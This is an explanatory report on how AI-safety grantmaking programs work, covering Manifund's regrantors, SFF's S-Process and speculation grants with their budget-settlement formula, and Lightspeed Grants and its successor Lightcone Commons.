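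The concern about SaferAI was that its leaders were inexperienced and it was growing too fast. Gleave stood by the grant, arguing that SaferAI was one of very few AI policy groups with any influence in the EU and that it couldn't take Coefficient Giving's money. This is a strong reply, because a group that can't take money from the largest funder depends more on other funders. Hendrycks also objected to the review, saying that AI Frontiers had been running for only two weeks. He thought WMDP was a fairer example because it had had more time to produce results.

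Chen's objection to the three grants was that donors could have supported the recipients in other ways. Chen stressed that the grants weren't necessarily bad, and that some of the recipients deserved much more money. Chen noticed that such grants tended to be large, to go to established organizations, and to come from a single, very busy regrantor. But Chen thought that busy people were often busy because they were good, and that famous regrantors made it easier to raise money.

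The three grants came to $550,000. Regrantors gave only about $189,000 to Richardson's three favorites: Timaeus, ChinaTalk and Gavin Leech's 2024 review of AI safety research. Neel Nanda, who had helped fund Leech's review, was less convinced than Richardson that it was a particularly good grant.

### What Joel Becker learned from $50,000

Becker, who funded both Long and ChinaTalk, is the regrantor whose record best supports Manifund's case. In 2023 Becker had a budget of $50,000 and expected a large professional network to be the main advantage, but the network mattered little. Only one of eight grants came from asking contacts for recommendations, and only the grant to Long relied on private knowledge that Becker would have had anyway.

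Becker suggested a few reasons for this. People may mention good opportunities in person more often than in reply to a request, and Becker had spent an unusually isolated year. Becker's contacts also weren't in the habit of looking for projects, and $50,000 was too little to attract proposals for new organizations.

Becker had more success looking for projects that other funders found too small or too politically awkward, and encouraging people to apply. Long and two other grantees asked for money only because Becker prompted them. Becker was the first donor to nearly all of the eight projects, and most later received substantial funding elsewhere. Becker also passed over some exciting proposals because more expert grantmakers could judge them more easily, and those grantmakers funded all of them.

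This is some of the best evidence for regranting, although Becker was judging their own grants. But Becker expected each regrantor to run out of good ideas fairly quickly, because a person's first few grants use up the best opportunities they already know about. Manifund similarly argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will beat a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. If both are right, Manifund should add regrantors rather than give much larger budgets to the ones it has. In the 2025 cycle, Becker gave away about $350,000, including $150,000 to Lyptus. Becker's assessment of Lyptus relied heavily on colleagues' views.

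### Complaints about the regrantors

A critic on LessWrong complained that many of the best regrantors seemed inactive. Manifund agreed that they were less active than it would like, and said that many grants had come in the last months of the year as each program ended. The 2025 record supports the complaint. Kidd and Chen made nearly half of the 146 grants, mostly small ones. Three announced regrantors made no grants, and two people gave just $100 each.

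The same critic thought Manifund didn't make clear to applicants how unlikely they were to get money. Someone who applies to a conventional fund knows that a person with a budget will read the application, but on Manifund nobody with money may look at it. Manifund replied that its standards were similar to other funders' and that anyone could see the unfunded projects on its homepage. By the critic's rough count, two thirds of the open proposals had no funding. The critic suggested publishing the success rate and sending regrantors proposals that matched their interests.

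The critic also objected to particular regrantors, especially Aschenbrenner and Tamay Besiroglu, whose views on AI strategy the critic considered dangerous. Manifund answered that it was less pessimistic about AI than some of its critics, and asked them to judge regrantors by their grants rather than their "vibe". It thought Aschenbrenner's one grant was pretty good, and pointed out that Besiroglu had not made any. The critic still objected because Aschenbrenner had given a large sum to people who already had plenty of funding. Richardson had raised a similar objection to the Epoch grant in Manifund's own review.

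## How do SFF's speculation grants and Lightspeed Grants work?

SFF gives people called Speculators budgets for fast grants, and a separate group of evaluators judges each grant some months later. SFF then uses a formula to give larger budgets to Speculators whose grants score well, whereas Manifund's staff decide which regrantors deserve larger budgets. Lightspeed Grants used an evaluation method similar to SFF's and borrowed its Speculators.

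### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes most of its grants in large rounds. These distributed about $2 million in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and $34.9 million in 2025.

Each round has its own evaluators, called Recommenders. A Recommender states how much each further dollar to an applicant would be worth. For example, the first $50,000 might let a researcher start work, while the next $50,000 might be worth half as much. Software then takes the Recommenders in turn, each time directing some money to the applicant whose next dollar that Recommender values most. Jaan Tallinn, the main funder, similarly states how much he values giving each Recommender more influence. The Recommenders discuss their disagreements and revise their numbers, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

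This method, the S-Process, favors projects that at least one Recommender is excited about, whereas the LTFF's averaging favored broad agreement. But it is slow, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund expects a round to take six to eight months.

### A faster route

Speculation grants can help projects that cannot wait that long. A single Speculator can approve a grant, sometimes within a week of the request, and most organizations receive the money within a month of approval. Applicants still have to complete the full application for the next round.

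According to *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, the program had about 40 Speculators with combined budgets of about $20 million, all provided by Tallinn. That is an average of about $500,000 each, several times what a typical Manifund regrantor gets. The program began with $4 million and had about 20 Speculators and $10 million when SFF first advertised it on the EA Forum. SFF does not appear to have published a start date, but the program was running by June 2023.

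A Speculator's budget is an entry in a spreadsheet. The Speculator recommends grants and SFF pays the grantees, though SFF does not commit to following every recommendation. SFF requires independent researchers to find a charity willing to receive the money for them, whereas Manifund can pay individuals directly.

SFF lets Speculators stay anonymous, and only 18 had agreed to appear on its public list. They included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group. SFF's grant announcements show the size of each speculation grant but not who approved it, so outsiders cannot compare Speculators' records the way they can compare those of Manifund's regrantors.

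### What the grantee receives

A speculation grant is an advance on the amount recommended in the next round. If a project has already received Y and the total recommended is Z, SFF pays a further max(0, Z − Y). The grantee keeps the whole advance even if it exceeds Z.

| Grantee | Speculation grant (Y) | Round's recommendation (Z) | Further payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | $72,000 | $179,000 | $107,000 |
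| Topos Institute, 2023 | $70,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| SecureBio, 2025 | $20,000 | $754,000 | $734,000 |
| Secure AI Project, 2025 | $520,000 | $383,000 | $0 |

The 2023 amounts come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for the second half of that year, and the later ones from its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

In the 2025 round, seven grantees had received more from Speculators than the Recommenders thought they should get. The excess came to $590,000, a small share of the roughly $7.7 million in speculation grants to projects on the list. But the list contains only projects that the round chose to fund, so it would omit a speculation grant to any project that the Recommenders then gave nothing.

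### How a Speculator's budget grows

When a Speculator makes a grant, SFF records an "impact future", a promise to adjust the Speculator's budget after the grant is valued in the next round. The Speculator never receives this money personally, whereas the Future Fund paid its regrantors.

SFF settles the impact futures in three steps:

1. The Recommenders' numbers determine what the grant was worth, compared with spending the same money at the rate of the best dollar in the round. A $50,000 grant can therefore be worth at most $50,000. If the Speculator is also a Recommender, SFF removes that person's numbers from the calculation.
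2. Tallinn chooses a total pot for settling all the speculation grants in the round. SFF divides the pot by the combined assessed value of those grants to get a common factor.
3. Each Speculator's budget rises by the assessed value of the grant times the common factor.

In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and makes a $50,000 grant, leaving $150,000. Based on the Recommenders' numbers, the grant was worth $33,000, and the common factor is 3. Alice gets back 3 × $33,000 = $99,000, so the new budget is $150,000 + $99,000 = $249,000. At that factor, Alice would have recovered the full $50,000 if the grant had been worth about $16,700.

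The factor depends on everyone else's grants too. Suppose two Speculators each start with $200,000 and make one $50,000 grant, and these are the only grants to settle. The Recommenders value one at $40,000 and the other at $10,000. If Tallinn sets a pot of $100,000, the factor is $100,000 ÷ $50,000 = 2. One Speculator gets back $80,000 and ends with $230,000, while the other gets back $20,000 and ends with $170,000. The program stays the same size, but $30,000 has moved from one Speculator to the other. A larger pot would make the program grow.

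### What the formula rewards

Speculators who want a larger budget have an incentive to predict what the next Recommenders will value. Recommenders usually judge a grant within months, before most projects have produced much, so the formula measures whether they agree with the Speculator rather than what the grant achieved. SFF acknowledges this incentive and leaves Speculators free to fund things the Recommenders are unlikely to value, though those who often do so will have less to spend.

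Recommenders' agreement is some evidence that a Speculator's grant was good, because they study applications and argue about them. They can also reward a Speculator for finding a project they had never heard of, as long as they like it once they see it. But they would not reward grants to projects whose value they fail to recognize, and an independent grantmaker could add the most by funding those projects.

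Five of the nine Recommenders SFF named in 2025 were also on its public list of Speculators. Removing people's judgements of their own grants prevents the most obvious abuse, but Speculators may still judge one another's grants and probably share many opinions.

Recommenders' opinions can also differ a lot between rounds. Recommenders thought the Topos Institute should get $4,000 in 2023 and $220,000 in 2025. Topos may have had a better proposal by then, but SFF also changes its Recommenders each round. Whoever backed Topos in 2023 had to settle at that year's valuation, because SFF does not reopen old impact futures.

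The formula may also favor small grants to well-regarded organizations. It values a $20,000 speculation grant according to the first $20,000 that the Recommenders want the organization to have, which is normally the most valuable part of its funding. A Speculator can therefore earn a good return by making a small grant to an organization that the round was going to fund generously anyway, even though the grant may change almost nothing except when the money arrives.

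The budget rule does not deter Speculators from funding dangerous projects, though their reputation and conscience may. A commenter on the EA Forum imagined a grant with a 10% chance of looking better than all the others combined, but enough potential for harm to make it a bad idea overall. If the grant's assessed value cannot fall below zero, the Speculator can lose only the amount granted but could win most of the pot. SFF's published formula does not mention negative values.

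### Speculators as gatekeepers

A speculation grant is now also the usual way to get an application considered in a round. SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants who receive one by two weeks after the deadline. Recommenders can add other applications but rarely do, and over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received a speculation grant.

This helps to explain why so many of the grants are small. Of the 82 projects on the 2025 list that had received a speculation grant, 43 got $40,000 or less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, got $20,000, but it is very unlikely to have needed that money to survive until it got another $734,000. In cases like this, the speculation grant seems to have served mainly to get the applicant into the round.

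With about 40 Speculators, an applicant has many chances to find a supporter. But an unusual project that none of them likes will probably get neither fast money nor a full evaluation. The program can therefore recreate the bottleneck that regranting is meant to avoid.

The Speculators' role has since widened. For 2026, SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million, partly through new rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. Speculators decide which round each application should enter, and SFF has not appointed specialists for the new subjects. SFF expected to announce the main results in September and the others by the end of November.

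### Lightspeed Grants

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, launched Lightspeed in June 2023. Lightcone's chief executive, Oliver Habryka, had designed SFF's speculation grants with the researcher Andrew Critch and made grants for the LTFF. Habryka described Lightspeed as "a kind of spinoff" of SFF that would give Tallinn and other funders a competing way to distribute money.

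Lightspeed was meant to be easier for applicants. Habryka thought existing funders asked for too much paperwork and often took months to reply. Lightspeed's application was supposed to take one or two hours, and individuals could apply for as little as $5,000. About five evaluators would judge the applications within 60 days. Tallinn was again the main funder, and the initial budget was $5 million.

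Applicants who needed an answer within 14 days could ask for a venture grant, Lightspeed's version of a speculation grant. SFF's Speculators made these grants from their existing balances, and Lightspeed planned to adjust the balances after evaluating the results. Habryka intended to recruit a separate group for the next round.

### Splitting the bill

Lightspeed also tried to keep donors from waiting for one another to pay, which Manifund's regrantors sometimes did. Its software first calculated what each evaluator would fund if no one else took part, then identified overlaps.

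Suppose four evaluators each want to give the same project $1,000. The software treats this as agreement that the project should get $1,000, not $4,000. Each evaluator pays $250 and gets $750 back, which the software spends on that evaluator's next choices. If those overlap too, it keeps making refunds until there is almost nothing left to refund.

A project therefore gets roughly what its most enthusiastic evaluator wants, and evaluators don't have to guess what the others will do. They still have some incentive to wait for others to fund it, because an evaluator who leaves the project off their list saves $250 and the other three still give it $1,000. Habryka said the method relied on assumptions that were "somewhat dubious but probably not too terrible".

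### What Lightspeed funded

Lightspeed received about 600 applications asking for about $150 million in total, or $350 million if every applicant got their maximum request. Habryka found $15 million to $20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at SFF and the LTFF, and suspected he would have found another $5 million to $10 million with more time.

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million across 95 projects, about one for every six applications. Half of the recommendations were for about $55,000 or less. The largest was $493,000 for Orthogonal, an AI safety research group. Smaller ones included $10,600 for someone to learn AI safety skills and $2,400 for a survey about communicating AI risk. Lightspeed also recommended about $198,000 for another grantmaker, the LTFF, to distribute.

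The money came in two tranches, of about $5.7 million and $4.0 million. Twenty-seven of the projects, including Timaeus, received nothing from the first. Habryka later explained that Lightspeed had reversed some of its rejections after receiving more money.

Lightspeed seems never to have published its own list of grants. The amounts appear in SFF's announcement for late 2023, where 68 of the 95 entries still have a placeholder where the grant's purpose should be. Habryka considered a separate list less urgent once SFF had published the amounts, and said Lightspeed might release a retrospective. It is difficult to learn much from the evaluators' choices without their reasons.

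### Was it fast?

Some applicants expected faster decisions because of the name Lightspeed Grants. One commenter suggested at the launch that "Quite Fast Grants" would be more accurate. Another later complained that decisions had taken much longer than expected, though less time than at many funders, and thought the S-Process was a strange choice for a program meant to be quick.

Habryka replied that the main round had finished on time or a week or two late, and that everyone had heard within two weeks whether they would get a venture grant. The dates support the claim about the main round. Applications closed on 6 July, and Lightspeed originally aimed to send decisions at the start of August but later expected to send them around 14 August.

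The claim about venture grants is more doubtful. On 29 July, 23 days after the deadline, Lightspeed emailed the more than 200 people who had chosen that option to say that it was too late for venture grants and that they would have to wait for the full round. Unless they had received an earlier answer, Lightspeed had missed its 14-day target. One applicant waited months for a decision because Lightspeed's email had bounced and nobody had noticed.

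### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed was expensive to run. It paid five evaluators $20,000 each, and the round took about eight months of Lightcone staff time, much of it Habryka's. Habryka estimated that continuing would cost about $500,000 a year.

Lightcone struggled to raise that money. Open Philanthropy said it would support only Lightcone's work on LessWrong, and soon stopped supporting that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone. Habryka said the lawsuit did not combine well with distributing millions of dollars.

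Lightspeed has not run again, but in 2026 Lightcone launched a successor, Lightcone Commons, the joint round that is to receive some of the LTFF's remaining money. According to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026), funders pay a 3% fee to the platform and another 2% to the evaluators. On a $20 million round, Lightcone would receive $600,000, which is more than its annual shortfall for Lightspeed. Lightcone hopes to run a round every three months, and Lightcone Commons has already decided the grants for its first round.

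Lightcone Commons also lets funders give people budgets for immediate grants, with a simpler repayment rule than SFF's. If someone gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates at least that much to it, the first $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. Funders can add more for grants that turn out especially well, or partly repay those that narrowly miss. In the discussion under *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka said he also planned to drop SFF's requirement that a project find someone to give it a fast grant before it can reach the evaluators.
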